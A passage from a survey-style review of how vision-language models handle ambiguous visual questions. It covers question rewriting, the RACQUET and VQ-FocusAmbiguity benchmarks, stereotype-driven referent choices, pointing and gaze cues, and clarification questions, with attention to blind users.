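| Model | Original question | Rewritten question | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 57.6% | 9.6 |
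| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 56.7% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 45.2% | 53.0% | 7.8 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 21.2% | 43.0% | 21.7 |

Newer models have overtaken all four. In a pilot with 100 English questions, the same models gained between 3.2 and 6.6 points.

Clearer wording also helped GPT-5 slightly more than web search did. It scored 57.6% on the rewritten questions without search and 55.6% on the original questions with search. Questions like "How do I do this?" are hard to search for. *Reasoning-Augmented Representations for Multimodal Retrieval* (2026) applies the same idea to finding documents by replacing "this animal" in a question with a description that a text search can use.

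Choi and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the models' difficulty comes from what users leave out. However, the rewrites sometimes add knowledge as well as clearer wording. One user asked whether there were more than three baby dragons, and the rewrite named the video game and the quest. This would help a model that understood the question but didn't recognise the game. The researchers had also removed items that any of their annotators found unclear, so questions with several equally good readings are probably rare in the data. The results show that models do better when given details that a capable rewriter can recover, but they provide little evidence about choosing between readings such as species and colour.

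The gain also depends on the model. *A Gaze-grounded Visual Question Answering Dataset for Clarifying Ambiguous Japanese Questions* (2024) reports that GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 34.1% to 39.3% when it received clarified questions, while a much smaller model's accuracy fell by 1 point.

### What a rewrite can't tell the model

Let M be the reading the user meant and r a rewrite. If a program produces r using only the image and the original question, then:

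p(M | v, q, r) = p(M | v, q)

Rewriting the question adds no evidence about what the user meant. If the species and colour readings were equally likely before rewriting, they are equally likely afterwards. A better model may guess correctly more often by making better use of the image and question, but it is still guessing. Further evidence can come from earlier conversation, the person's reason for asking, or a clarifying question. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* compares rewriting with asking directly.

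### Showing the rewritten question to the user

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues suggest that the system could display the rewritten question beside its answer, as a speaker might restate a question from the audience before replying. Someone who asked what kind of flowers these were and got "What color are the flowers? Purple" would know that the system had answered a different question, and might learn to ask for the species next time.

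The displayed question must be the one the system answered, but a second model that writes it afterwards may produce a different question. Suppose a VQA model answers "blue" about the pillow on the left. The rewriter receives only "blue" and the image, so it could write a question about a blue blanket or the wrong pillow. A system that rewrites the question first, as RepARe does, can display the exact question it answered.

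The user must also notice a mistake and correct it. *Who's That Player?* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design with 16 people who watched football in a virtual scene and asked questions aloud. The system marked which player, place, period or statistic it had assumed. In some trials, the researchers made it choose a plausible but less likely reading.

Most of the assumptions were easier to inspect when they were marked, and people used more corrective language than with a speech-only version. But they corrected the system in only 38% of the trials in which it showed the wrong reading. Lee and colleagues attribute this mainly to the effort of making a correction, especially when it required precise wording.

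People checking a medicine bottle have more time and more reason to be careful than people watching a fast game. The system also used visual markers, which wouldn't help a blind user. A spoken reply could include the reading of the question in the answer. "The drug's name is ibuprofen" is barely longer than "ibuprofen", and it would remind someone who wanted the strength that they hadn't heard it yet.

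A system could also make correction easier by offering more than one reading. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a text-only model to write several interpretations of a question, each followed by its answer. They rewarded it for giving all known answers to ambiguous questions and penalised extra answers to clear ones. The training required no examples of rewritten questions.

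Three people judged 172 of the resulting pairs and found that the interpretation matched its answer about 90% of the time. Some interpretations were useless, such as "The question is ambiguous", and others were sensible but came with a wrong answer. The model also gave unneeded interpretations of clear questions. When these questions were about short passages, only 41% of its answers matched the reference, according to a model judge, so users would often have to read past interpretations they didn't need.

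## How models answer when several objects fit the question

If someone asks "What color is the bus?" about a photograph of three buses, a model can ask which bus they mean, give the color of all three, or choose one and answer "red". Testoni and colleagues built RACQUET to find out which response models give when the question has not been rewritten to remove the ambiguity. They tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, posted the work in December 2024, and published it in 2025.

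### What RACQUET contains

The larger part of RACQUET has 500 questions about 373 photographs from MS COCO. One person wrote all the questions, using singular phrases such as "the bus" or "the person" when the photograph showed several buses or people. The writer avoided asking about anything that stood out from the rest.

A sighted person looking at three buses would seldom say "the bus" unless one had already come up in conversation, so the questions are more realistic for blind users, who may not know about the other two.

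RACQUET has no reference answers, because red, blue and green could each be right for one of the buses. Testoni and colleagues instead sort replies by how they deal with the ambiguity:

| Class | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Asks which referent the person means, or describes several | "Which one?" or "One is red and two are blue." |
| Implicit | Describes one referent, but adds something that sets it apart | "The bus on the left is red." |
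| High risk | Describes one referent as if there were no others | "The bus is red." |

An implicit reply gives the asker a chance to notice that the model has chosen the wrong bus.

One photograph shows three people dressed for skiing and is paired with the question "What is the person wearing?" GPT-4o described "the person in the middle", implicitly acknowledging that there were others. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro described all three people. Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model, replied that the person was wearing a blue jacket and did not indicate that anyone else was in the picture. One human participant asked, "Which one of them?"

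A model judge, Llama 3 70B, classified the replies from their text alone, without the image. On a sample of 50, its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.94). The researchers also read about 50 replies from each model and found them generally accurate, though accuracy doesn't affect how a reply is classified.

Judging without the image may also put too many answers in the implicit class. For example, "The double-decker bus is red" seems to single out one bus, but it doesn't if all three buses are double-deckers.

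### How people and models replied

Testoni and colleagues gave 25 of the questions to four people not otherwise involved in the project. Of their 100 replies, 91 were explicit, split about equally between clarification questions and descriptions of several referents.

No model came close to that. GPT-4o had the highest share of explicit replies, at 43.3%. Molmo 7B-D, a small open model, had the lowest share of high-risk replies, at 17.1%. Its explicit share was at most 43.3%, so at least 39% of its replies must have been implicit. LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat gave high-risk replies more than 79% of the time.

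All the explicit replies from models described several referents, and none asked a question. GPT-4o described several referents about as often as people did, in 43% of its replies compared with about 45% of theirs. Almost all of the gap between them arises because people asked a question in many of the remaining cases, whereas GPT-4o chose an object and answered.

The human sample is small, but a gap of 48 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. With 100 independent replies, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way, but it is wider here because only four people took part and they saw only 25 of the questions.

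A bigger concern is that the participants may not have behaved as they would in ordinary conversation. If they answered all 25 questions in a row, they may have come to expect the ambiguity, whereas a model processes each question separately. People may also ask for clarification more readily in a study than at a bus stop, where a wrong guess is easy to correct.

The models' settings also made some difference. In the main test, each model always chose its most probable next word. In a small additional test that allowed some randomness, about half the replies were explicit, still far below the human share.

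### Inviting questions and asking for reasoning

Testoni and colleagues then tested GPT-4o's May 2024 release, LLaVA-34B and Molmo 7B-D with a sentence added to each question. The first sentence they tried was "Let me know if you need further information to answer the question." With it, GPT-4o and, to a lesser extent, LLaVA gave explicit replies more often, but Molmo gave them less often. Nearly all the explicit replies were still lists.

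The sentence allows a model to ask for clarification but doesn't specify when. More direct instructions led some newer models to ask more often when *AmbiSteer* tested them on other data.

The second addition was an instruction to explain the reasoning step by step before giving a final answer. This made GPT-4o's final answers worse. With it, Molmo had the highest share of explicit final answers, at 16.1%, so GPT-4o's share must have fallen from 43.3% to at most 16.1%.

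GPT-4o nonetheless mentioned several referents in 69% of its step-by-step replies. Its final answer acknowledged the ambiguity in 16% of all step-by-step replies, so in at least 53% it mentioned several referents but gave a final answer that didn't acknowledge the ambiguity. LLaVA and Molmo also mentioned several referents more often in their reasoning than in their final answers.

GPT-4o may have recognised the ambiguity and then ignored it, or it may only have been describing the scene. A model can write that there are three buses, note that the nearest is red and answer "red" without relating the number of buses to the words "the bus". The 69% includes both cases. The request for "the final answer" may also have encouraged the models to choose one object.

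The 69% figure is also less certain than the others, because the model judge agreed less closely with people on this task (a kappa of 0.76 on 25 replies).

*Looking Beyond the One* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of ambiguity inside more recent models rather than in their written answers. It defines a visual question as ambiguous if several regions of the image each support a different valid answer. By default, the models underreported ambiguity, but their hidden states, the lists of numbers they compute while processing a question, contained information about it. When the researchers used this information to decide when a model should answer for several regions, the model gave more of the valid answers without adding too many invalid ones.

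This makes it less likely that the models fail to detect the other objects. It doesn't prove that they recognize the question as ambiguous, since researchers can often extract information from a model's hidden states that the model doesn't use when it answers.

### Which object a model chooses

Testoni and colleagues suspected that saliency determines which object a model describes when it picks only one of several, such as one of three buses. They checked two simple signs of saliency, an object's size and its closeness to the centre of the image. They used Segment Anything, a program that outlines objects, to find the possible referents in each photograph, then matched each implicit or high-risk reply to the object it described.

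The baseline for these results was a random choice among the possible referents. With n referents, a random choice selects the largest or most central one with probability 1/n if the same object is both, and 2/n if they are different objects. For three buses, that is 33% or 67%.

| Model | Chose the largest or most central object | Expected from random choice | Estimated share that always follows saliency |
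|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 44.5% | 59% |
| LLaVA-34B | 76.1% | 51.5% | 51% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 76.6% | 49.5% | 54% |

The last column is a rough estimate based on the other two. It assumes that in a share s of replies the model always picks the largest or most central object, and that in the rest it picks at random:

observed = s + (1 − s) × chance

s = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

On this assumption, size and position account for a little over half of the choices. The real process is probably more complicated. Large objects are often closer to the camera and in sharper focus, and caption writers tend to mention them first, so a model may have learned to choose them for any of these reasons. The models also chose an object that was neither the largest nor the most central in nearly a quarter of the single-referent replies.

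The data don't really test Testoni and colleagues' claim that these features "do not affect humans". People gave explicit replies 91% of the time, which leaves only nine replies that might show which object a person would choose. If the researchers had told people to describe just one bus, many might have picked the big one in the middle too. The human replies do show that people rarely treated these small differences in size and position as enough to settle the question.

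People also tend to point a camera at what interests them, so the most salient object may often be the one the asker means. RACQUET doesn't record which object the asker meant, so it can't show whether a model should rely on this tendency when choosing a response.

### When nobody stands out

If models favour one object because it is more salient, they should list several answers more often when the objects are equally prominent. Testoni and colleagues tested this with 45 images they generated with DALL-E 3. Each image shows two people of similar size, at a similar distance from the centre, in T-shirts of different colours. They asked the models, "What is the person wearing?"

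GPT-4o and Molmo gave explicit replies in all but one case. LLaVA did so for only a quarter of the images.

The researchers then repeated the test with 20 real photographs of a man and a woman of similar size, cropping them where necessary so that the two people were equally far from the centre. GPT-4o was explicit every time and Molmo in all but two cases, while LLaVA mostly gave high-risk replies. So the result doesn't depend on the images being artificial.

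For GPT-4o and Molmo, a failure that affected more than half of the replies in the main test almost disappeared. This is the strongest evidence against concluding that these models can't handle referential ambiguity, since both could describe two people without any special prompt or training.

Equal saliency may not be the whole explanation, because the images in this test, unlike the main ones, all show exactly two candidates. A model can describe two T-shirts in one sentence, but six parked cars would need a much longer reply, and a model trained to be brief might describe only one car even if all six were equally prominent. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the number of candidates fixed and changing only their size and position, for example by cropping the same photograph in different ways.

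### Stereotypes as a way of choosing

The second part of RACQUET uses the same 45 generated images but adds an adjective to the question, as in "What is the assertive person wearing?" The two people differ in gender in 15 of the images, in ethnicity in another 15, and in whether they have a visible disability in the other 15.

Testoni and colleagues took the adjectives from earlier research on stereotypes, for example that women are emotional, Black people are sporty and disabled people are heroic. This gave them 240 image-question pairs.

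A photograph of two people in T-shirts doesn't show which of them is assertive, so a question about what the assertive person is wearing is visually underspecified as well as ambiguous. A model that describes only one person has to guess. It can avoid guessing with an explicit reply, such as "The woman is wearing a red T-shirt and the man is wearing a ..."

The researchers sorted all the replies by hand into explicit, stereotypical and anti-stereotypical. When asked about "the rational person" in a picture of a man and a woman, GPT-4o described the man's light blue shirt (stereotypical) and Molmo described the woman's yellow T-shirt (anti-stereotypical).

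When the question was about "the person", GPT-4o and Molmo described both people almost every time. When the question included an adjective, they gave explicit replies much less often than even in the main test. LLaVA gave them slightly more often than in the main test, but still very rarely. The few explicit replies were again lists rather than clarification questions.

When the models chose one person, they usually chose the one who fitted the stereotype. The only exception was Molmo, whose stereotypical and anti-stereotypical replies were nearly balanced on the images of a man and a woman.

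These replies are hard to recognise as biased. "The rational person is wearing a light blue shirt" is correct about the shirt and does not mention gender. A blind user who heard it might assume that the photograph showed something rational about the person.

People are more likely to ask about "the doctor" or "the boss" in a photograph than about "the assertive person". If the picture shows a man and a woman in similar clothes, a model could choose between them in the same way. RACQUET doesn't test questions about roles like these, so this is only a plausible extension of its findings.

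### Why an adjective makes such a difference

GPT-4o must have detected both people, since it described both in the same pictures when the question had no adjective. It likely chose one because "the assertive person" sounds as if it identifies someone. A cooperative listener assumes the asker had a reason to include the word and looks for the person it fits best. This works well for "the tall person", because height is visible. When nothing visible fits, a model may fall back on associations from its training data.

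On this account, the model has two separate problems. It guesses when it shouldn't, and a stereotype influences its guess. A model that chose the man half the time would have only the first problem. Asking about "the left-handed person" would be one way to measure guessing by itself, since handedness is usually just as invisible in a photograph but isn't strongly associated with gender.

Training a model to describe both people would keep stereotypes out of these replies, but the association would remain and could affect other tasks, such as writing a story about two colleagues. If the model still guessed which person was meant, reducing the association would make its errors fairer, but half of the replies could still be about the wrong person.

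The evidence is better for gender than for ethnicity or disability. An image generator can add its own stereotypes, perhaps by giving the man a more confident posture, so a model might be responding to something visible in the image. Testoni and colleagues inspected every image and found a similar pattern when they asked the gender questions about the 20 real photographs. They couldn't find suitable photographs for ethnicity or disability, so those results come from 15 generated images per category. They tested only three models on this part of the dataset.

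### Newer models

Much stronger models have since replaced all of those in the study, and no published work appears to have rerun either part of RACQUET on them. Papers that cite RACQUET tend to use other data. *AmbiSteer*, for example, names it as motivation but tests three newer open models on other datasets. By default, those models almost never asked for clarification, though they listed possible referents more often.

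The most encouraging result comes from *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used questions that fitted more than one object in CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. When asked about a property such as colour, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned several shapes in 79% of its replies. It did so in only 3% of replies to clear questions, so it wasn't just listing every shape in the scene.

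This is well above GPT-4o's 43.3%, but it doesn't show how much models have improved. CLEVR's images of plain shapes are more like the test image of two people in T-shirts than a photograph of a busy street, and GPT-4o already listed both people almost every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro might do much worse on RACQUET's photographs, or just as well.

Results on real photographs are less encouraging. In *IRIS* (Madinei, Karmakar and colleagues, 2026), ten people each looked at 40 photographs and asked an ambiguous question aloud about each one. They then clicked on the object they had meant, which RACQUET does not record.

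Ten models from 2025, given only the image and the question, answered correctly about the intended object in about 50% to 59% of cases. GPT-5 scored 53.7%, Claude Opus 4.1 55.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.3%. The exact level is uncertain because Madinei and colleagues report two scores for GPT-5 Mini under the same condition, 49.7% in this comparison and 35.2% in another analysis, where it scored 83.0% on clear questions.

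These scores don't measure how often a model chose the intended object, because an answer about the wrong mug is still correct if both mugs are the same colour. The participants were also told to ask ambiguous questions, which people don't normally do on purpose. Even so, a model that answered about the wrong mug half the time would be little use to someone asking whether theirs was full.

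## Using image regions and other visual cues to settle what is meant

If a user asks about "the mug" and the photograph shows two, a system could outline both and let the user choose, instead of guessing which one they meant. To do this, it must link the words "the mug" to parts of the image, which researchers call visual grounding. Question grounding means finding every region that a question's words could refer to, and answer grounding means finding the region that supports an answer.

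*VQA Therapy* (Chen, Anjum and Gurari, 2023) includes the question "What is above the cooktop?", which people answered with "cabinets" and "hood". The question grounding is the cooktop, while the answer groundings are the cabinets and the hood. If the kitchen has only one cooktop, asking the user which cooktop they mean would be pointless, even though the two answers refer to different parts of the image.

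### Do different answers rest on different regions?

Chen and colleagues began with 27,741 questions from VizWiz and VQA v2, each with at least two answers that several people had given. Two crowd workers reviewed each answer. They looked at one answer at a time, decided whether it was correct, and outlined the evidence for it if a single outline was enough.

The researchers compared outlines by intersection over union (IoU), which is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap:

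IoU(A, B) = area of (A ∩ B) / area of (A ∪ B)

They kept an answer if its two outlines had an IoU of at least 0.75, and treated two answers as referring to the same region if their outlines had an IoU above 0.9.

This left 5,825 questions. In 15.7% of them, people based their answers on different regions (22% for VizWiz and 7% for VQA v2). Most of these regions overlapped, as when one person uses the whole packet and another uses the words on it. Only 99 questions, or 1.7% of the total, had answers based on completely separate regions, such as the cabinets and the hood.

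Questions about text often had several answer regions, while questions about colour usually had one. People might call a cloth "khaki", "tan" or "brown" while looking at the same part of it. Difficult questions also tended to have one region, because people agreed on what the question referred to, such as a particular bird, but not on the answer, such as its species.

The link with ambiguity is harder to interpret. Ambiguity, synonyms and level of detail were all common reasons for disagreement when answers had several regions. But the 2019 workers had also ticked "ambiguous" for over 85% of the questions with synonyms, so the labels can't separate ambiguity from synonyms. A shared region also doesn't rule out ambiguity, since "daisy" and "purple" both refer to the same flowers.

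The 15.7% may be too low. At the last step, the researchers dropped more than half of the remaining questions because the two workers' outlines didn't match, and some of those workers may have had different objects in mind. For 36% of the VQA v2 answers and 16% of the VizWiz answers, at least one worker also marked the answer incorrect, although at least two people had originally given it.

Models did poorly on this data in 2023. Chen and colleagues trained ViLT to predict whether a question's answers would be based on different image regions. It identified 37% of the questions whose answers were, and 59% of its positive predictions were right. Another model, SeqTR, outlined the evidence for each answer with an average intersection over union (IoU) of 72% when a question's answers shared one region and 44% when they were based on several.

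Tran, Aboah and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Model-based PolyFormer for Recognizing Visual Questions with Multiple Answer Groundings*, report an F1 score of 80.7 on the prediction task, which placed them in the top three of a competition. They don't state which outcome the score covers. If it covers shared regions, a program that always predicted a shared region would have scored about 89 on the 2023 test data. Their system predicts different regions only when its outlines don't overlap at all, but most of the different regions in the data overlap.

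### Outlining everything a question could refer to

*Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* applies grounding to the question. Its dataset, VQ-FocusAmbiguity, has 5,500 questions from four sources:

| Source | Photographs | Origin of the questions | Ambiguous | Unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO | Everyday scenes with objects and their parts already outlined | Crowd workers, with suggestions from GPT-4o | 2,272 | 2,272 |
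| MSRA-B | One prominent object | Random variants of "What is this?" | 0 | 626 |
| VQA v2 | Everyday scenes | The original dataset | 91 | 82 |
| VizWiz | Taken by blind people | The original dataset | 74 | 83 |

For each PACO image, one of five experienced crowd workers provided an ambiguous question and a clear one, then selected every outlined object or part that each question could refer to. They wrote 55% of the ambiguous questions from scratch, accepted 31% from GPT-4o unchanged and edited the other 14%. The researchers spot-checked the work throughout.

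The questions from VQA v2 and VizWiz came from the *VQA Therapy* data. One researcher checked 4,440 of them for ambiguity, but only 330 are among the 5,500. Two colleagues verified those 330. The people who outlined the regions did not see the answers, which could have influenced them.

Only 165 of the 4,440 questions (3.7%) were ambiguous in this sense, although people had given different answers to all 4,440. This is far below the share of disagreements that crowd workers called ambiguous in 2019. The gap is partly due to the definition, which covers only referential ambiguity and so excludes the daisy question. The earlier filtering had probably also removed many questions with several possible referents.

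The cause of the ambiguity differed between VQA v2 and VizWiz. For 85% of the ambiguous VQA v2 questions, the picture showed several things of the same kind, such as kites. For 89% of those from VizWiz, it showed things of different kinds, and the question was usually vague, such as "What is this?" A program that only counts objects of the kind named in the question would miss most of the VizWiz cases.

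The 330 questions also show that answer regions are a poor substitute for question regions. The two differed for 79% of the ambiguous questions and 36% of the clear ones. Of the 165 ambiguous questions, 90 had only one answer region, so a system that looked for ambiguity in the answer regions would have missed them. Sometimes there was only one region because the answers described only the object that was central or easiest to see.

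### Recognising that a question is ambiguous

In the first of two tasks, a model receives an image and a question and must reply "ambiguous" or "unambiguous". The researchers measured accuracy, weighted F1 score, and how often each model replied "ambiguous" or gave no clear answer. They tried five prompts per model. The simplest gave a definition of ambiguity, while others called for step-by-step reasoning or included worked examples.

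| Model | Accuracy, simplest prompt | Accuracy, best prompt | Share called ambiguous, simplest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 63.0% | 70.9% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 69.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 57.2% | 65.5% | 79.1% |
| Molmo 7B | 38.5% | 56.9% | 99.5% |
| InternVL2 76B | 55.0% | 56.7% | 28.5% |

About 56% of the test questions are unambiguous, so a program that always replied "unambiguous" would be about as accurate as Molmo and InternVL2 at their best. GPT-4o used the picture, since its accuracy never rose above 46% when given only the question. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy by just 1.6 points, but the dataset has only 70 training examples. Much stronger models have since replaced all five.

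GPT-4o often called ambiguous questions unambiguous when one object stood out, in line with models' general bias toward large, central objects. It also called some clear questions ambiguous. One was about the title of the blue-covered book in the middle of the picture, although only one book had a blue cover. Another was "What is on the table?", when the picture showed one table with several kinds of food on it. That question has several correct answers, but it is clear which table it refers to.

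### Locating every plausible region

The second task is to outline every region that a question could refer to. GLaMM, a model that outlines objects described in words, attempted this both on its own and with descriptions written by GPT-4o. In a third system, Molmo marked points on the image and Segment Anything turned each point into an outline.

Let P be the area a system outlines and R₁ to Rₙ the correct regions. Two of the three scores are:

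union IoU = IoU(P, R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ)

max IoU = the largest value of IoU(P, Rᵢ)

If a system perfectly outlines one of three equally large buses, its max IoU is 1 but its union IoU is 1/3. The third score, mean average precision (mAP), is higher when the system outlines each region separately and accurately, and falls when outlines are missing or wrong.

| System | Best mAP | Best union IoU | Best max IoU |
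|---|---|---|---|
| GLaMM | 13.2 | 41.9 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4o with GLaMM | 14.2 | 41.0 | 47.8 |
| Molmo with Segment Anything | 24.3 | 36.4 | 45.4 |

GLaMM always produced a single outline, however many objects there were. GPT-4o often described the wrong number of regions, and sometimes described the answer instead of what the question was about. Molmo was more likely to point to several objects, which probably explains its higher mAP, but Segment Anything could outline just the leg when given a point on a duck. Scores were lower when a question could refer to many regions, when it was about part of an object, and when the question and answer regions differed.

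### Choosing a region without seeing it

*Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* suggests an interface that outlines every plausible region and asks the user to click on one or more. A simpler version would warn the user that the question is ambiguous, so they could reword it or take another photograph. The paper doesn't test either idea with users, though researchers have since used its dataset to test a model that asks clarification questions.

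The click interface would work well for a sighted user choosing among three medicine bottles, but a blind user would need to hear the choices, for example "a tall bottle on the left, a short one in the middle and a box on the right". Position and shape would be more useful than colour because the person can check them by touch. The ambiguous questions in VQ-FocusAmbiguity have a median of three regions, few enough to describe aloud, but some PACO images have more than 30.

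Missed regions would also be harder for a blind user to notice. A sighted person would see that the bottle they meant had no outline, but someone who hears only two descriptions may assume the photograph shows only two bottles and pick the one that sounds closer to what they meant. Offering "something else" as a choice would help, as would asking the person to move the other bottles away and take a new photograph.

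### Pointing and looking

A blind person holding a bottle could show which one they mean by putting a finger on it before taking the photograph, instead of choosing from a list. *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (Choi, Miles and colleagues, 2026) presents 4,000 synthetic and 400 real videos, filmed from the user's viewpoint, with questions that depend on where the user is pointing. In one example, a person points at two black pots and asks about them, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-32B both reply that the pots are different colours. To help models, the researchers estimate the 3D positions of points on the hand and supply them with the video.

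*Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (2026) introduced a similar benchmark with 10,567 synthetic examples and 1,162 real ones. Pointing is still ambiguous, because a finger on a bottle could mean the bottle, its label or its cap. *Beyond Language* (2026) therefore combines pointing, which gives an approximate location, with words such as "that boy", which narrow down the kind of thing meant.

Sighted people also give a cue unintentionally, because they tend to look at an object as they start asking about it. In their study of ambiguous spoken questions, Madinei and colleagues used an eye tracker to record where each person looked. They marked where the person's gaze had rested, from one second before the person spoke to one second after, and gave the model both the marked image and the original.

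Gaze raised accuracy on the ambiguous questions by about 23 points for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 76.5% and 82.3%. The smallest of the ten models gained only 2.5 points, which could be chance. Gaze made no significant difference on clear questions. The method failed when, for example, someone's gaze fell between two doors or missed the relevant chair. All ten participants had normal or corrected vision, and the method offers little to people who can't direct their gaze at an object.

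*A Gaze-grounded Visual Question Answering Dataset for Clarifying Ambiguous Japanese Questions* uses the gaze of a person in the photograph, who is imagined to be asking the question. Japanese speakers often leave out the subject or object of a sentence, so a listener may have to follow the speaker's gaze to know what they mean. The dataset has 17,276 questions about 10,760 images.

The best model that received the true gaze region scored 40.09%, compared with 36.80% for the baseline. But an otherwise identical model that received the whole image instead scored 40.06%. The gain therefore seems to come from the added network layers, and this small model probably learned little from the gaze itself.

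### When the scene explains an indirect remark

Sometimes the picture alone is enough to work out what someone means. *VAGUE* (Nam, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) tests this with indirect requests. In one example, a speaker says to someone at a dining table, "Hey person1, did someone forget to pay the electricity bill?" The speaker wants them to adjust the lamp, and a model must choose this meaning from four options.

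Each wrong option is a different kind of mistake. Checking for billing errors takes the remark literally, opening the curtains relies on something that isn't in the picture, and checking a candle fits a different scene.

The benchmark has 1,677 images, of which 1,144 come from a collection of film and online video scenes and 533 from cameras that people wore in daily life. GPT-4o first wrote a direct request for each image, then three indirect versions of it. People chose the best version and removed items with low ratings. No real speaker was involved, so the "correct" meaning is the one GPT-4o started from.

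Nam and colleagues gave the models no image, a short caption they had written themselves, or the image. These are some of the results on the film and video scenes, where random guessing would score 25%:

| Model | No image | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 29.6% | 55.6% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | 69.5% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.2% | 62.4% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 11.1% | 25.6% | 46.8% |

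Visual information helped every model, but GPT-4o and Gemini did better with their own captions than with the images. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the two models making more mistakes about what the images showed when given the images. On a sample of 400 items with images, people scored 94% and the best model, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, scored 72.3%. The most common mistake for most models, including Qwen, was taking a remark literally.

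*VAGUE* numbers the people in each picture, so a model doesn't have to work out who "person1" is. Its requests were also meant to have one clear solution. The scores therefore measure how well models find a meaning that the scene supports, and provide little evidence of how they would handle a request that could refer to either of two lamps in a room.

### When only one reading is true of the picture

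An image can also settle how the parts of a sentence fit together. "A horse and a bird flying" could mean that both animals are flying or that only the bird is, and a picture of a horse standing on the ground rules out the first reading. *LaViSA* tests this with 700 sentences, 100 for each of seven kinds of structural ambiguity. Each sentence has two or three readings, and DALL-E 3 generated an image for each reading, giving 1,503 items in all. The model receives the sentence, one image and the possible readings, and chooses the reading that fits the image.

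The benchmark reports the share of images a model gets right and the share of sentences for which it gets every image right. A model that always chooses the same reading of a sentence scores zero on the second measure, as with the pairs in CODIS.

| What is unclear | Gemini 3.1 Pro, images | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sentences | GPT-5.2, images | GPT-5.2, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a verb phrase describes | 97.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
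| What a prepositional phrase describes | 94.0% | 88.0% | 94.0% | 89.0% |
| What a pronoun refers to | 90.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 81.0% |
| How many nouns an adjective covers | 90.5% | 82.0% | 87.5% | 76.0% |
| How many nouns a word like "flying" covers | 84.5% | 73.0% | 82.5% | 66.0% |
| How to fill in missing words | 83.2% | 67.0% | 71.1% | 37.0% |
| How "and" and "or" group things | 85.0% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
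| Average | 88.9% | 77.7% | 83.4% | 67.1% |

The best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, averaged 81.9% on images and 64.3% on sentences. Two people who matched the images to the readings made the intended match 92.9% of the time, so unclear images may have caused some of the models' errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on photorealistic images (92.2%) than on cartoons (83.4%).

*LaViSA* interprets the gap between the two scores as a sign that models don't consistently track how a change in the picture changes the meaning. The evidence for this varies. If a model's errors on a sentence's two images were independent, its sentence score would be about the square of its image score. For Gemini on verb phrases, that gives 0.97² ≈ 94%, which matches its actual score. For GPT-5.2 on missing words, it gives 0.711² ≈ 51%, well above the actual 37%, so GPT-5.2 probably often used the same reading regardless of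 the picture.

In "The lion eats the chicken. Also the cat.", the missing words leave it unclear whether the cat is eating or being eaten. In a similar item about chasing, the lion and the cat were both chasing the chicken. One of the Qwen models identified all three animals but interpreted the lion as chasing the cat because the cat was slightly ahead.

### When a visual cue is enough

Whether a cue c, such as a glance or a pointing finger, helps to choose between two readings M₁ and M₂ depends on how much more likely it is under one than the other. With v for the image and q for the question, Bayes' rule gives:

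p(M₁ | v, q, c) / p(M₂ | v, q, c) = [p(M₁ | v, q) / p(M₂ | v, q)] × [p(c | M₁, v, q) / p(c | M₂, v, q)]

Suppose, for illustration, that a user is equally likely to mean either of two mugs, and that people are four times as likely to look at the mug they mean as at the other. If the user glances at the left mug, there is an 80% chance that it is the intended one. That would be good enough for a question about colour but too low for a choice between two medicines, where the system should at least name the bottle it has chosen.

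Outlines that a program draws from only the image and the question, like a rewritten question, add no evidence about which mug the person meant, so the last ratio is 1. They mainly help by showing the person that there is a choice to make. When the person selects an outline, that selection provides evidence.

In *LaViSA*, the image can settle which reading is meant because each sentence is a true description of its picture, so any reading that doesn't match is wrong. This test doesn't work for questions, because they aren't true or false. A photograph of three buses, for example, is compatible with a question about any of them. The image can still rule out a reading that would make the question senseless, such as one about a bowl when there is no bowl.

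When someone asks "What is this?" with a finger on a medicine bottle, the finger shows which bottle they mean, but not whether they want the drug's name or its strength.

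## Asking the user a clarification question

When someone points at a medicine bottle and asks "What is this?", a system can ask, "Do you want the drug's name or its strength?" The person's reply gives the system new evidence about what they meant. Rewriting the question or outlining parts of the picture can't provide that evidence.

To clarify a question, a model has to notice that it needs more information, ask for something useful, and then use the reply. *Clarify or Answer* gives the example of a user who shows a model a twelve-hour clock reading 10:20 and asks what time it is on a 24-hour schedule. The answer is 10:20 in the morning and 22:20 in the evening, and the picture doesn't show which it is. A model that doesn't notice the ambiguity will just pick one. One model asked, "What is the current time on a 24-hour clock?", which only repeats the user's question. After training, the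 system asked whether it was morning or afternoon, was told it was morning, and answered 10:20. It could still have failed at the last step, for example by answering 10:20 if the user had said "evening".

The chance that asking helps is the product of the three parts:

p(asking helps) = p(notices) × p(useful question | notices) × p(uses reply | useful question)

If a model hypothetically succeeded at each part 80% of the time, asking would help with only about half of the questions that needed clarification.

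### How ClearVQA makes clear questions ambiguous

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* introduced ClearVQA to test the whole clarification exchange. The researchers took clear questions with known answers and made them ambiguous. VQA v2 has naturally ambiguous questions, but no record of what the askers meant, so a simulated user couldn't tell whether a model had understood.

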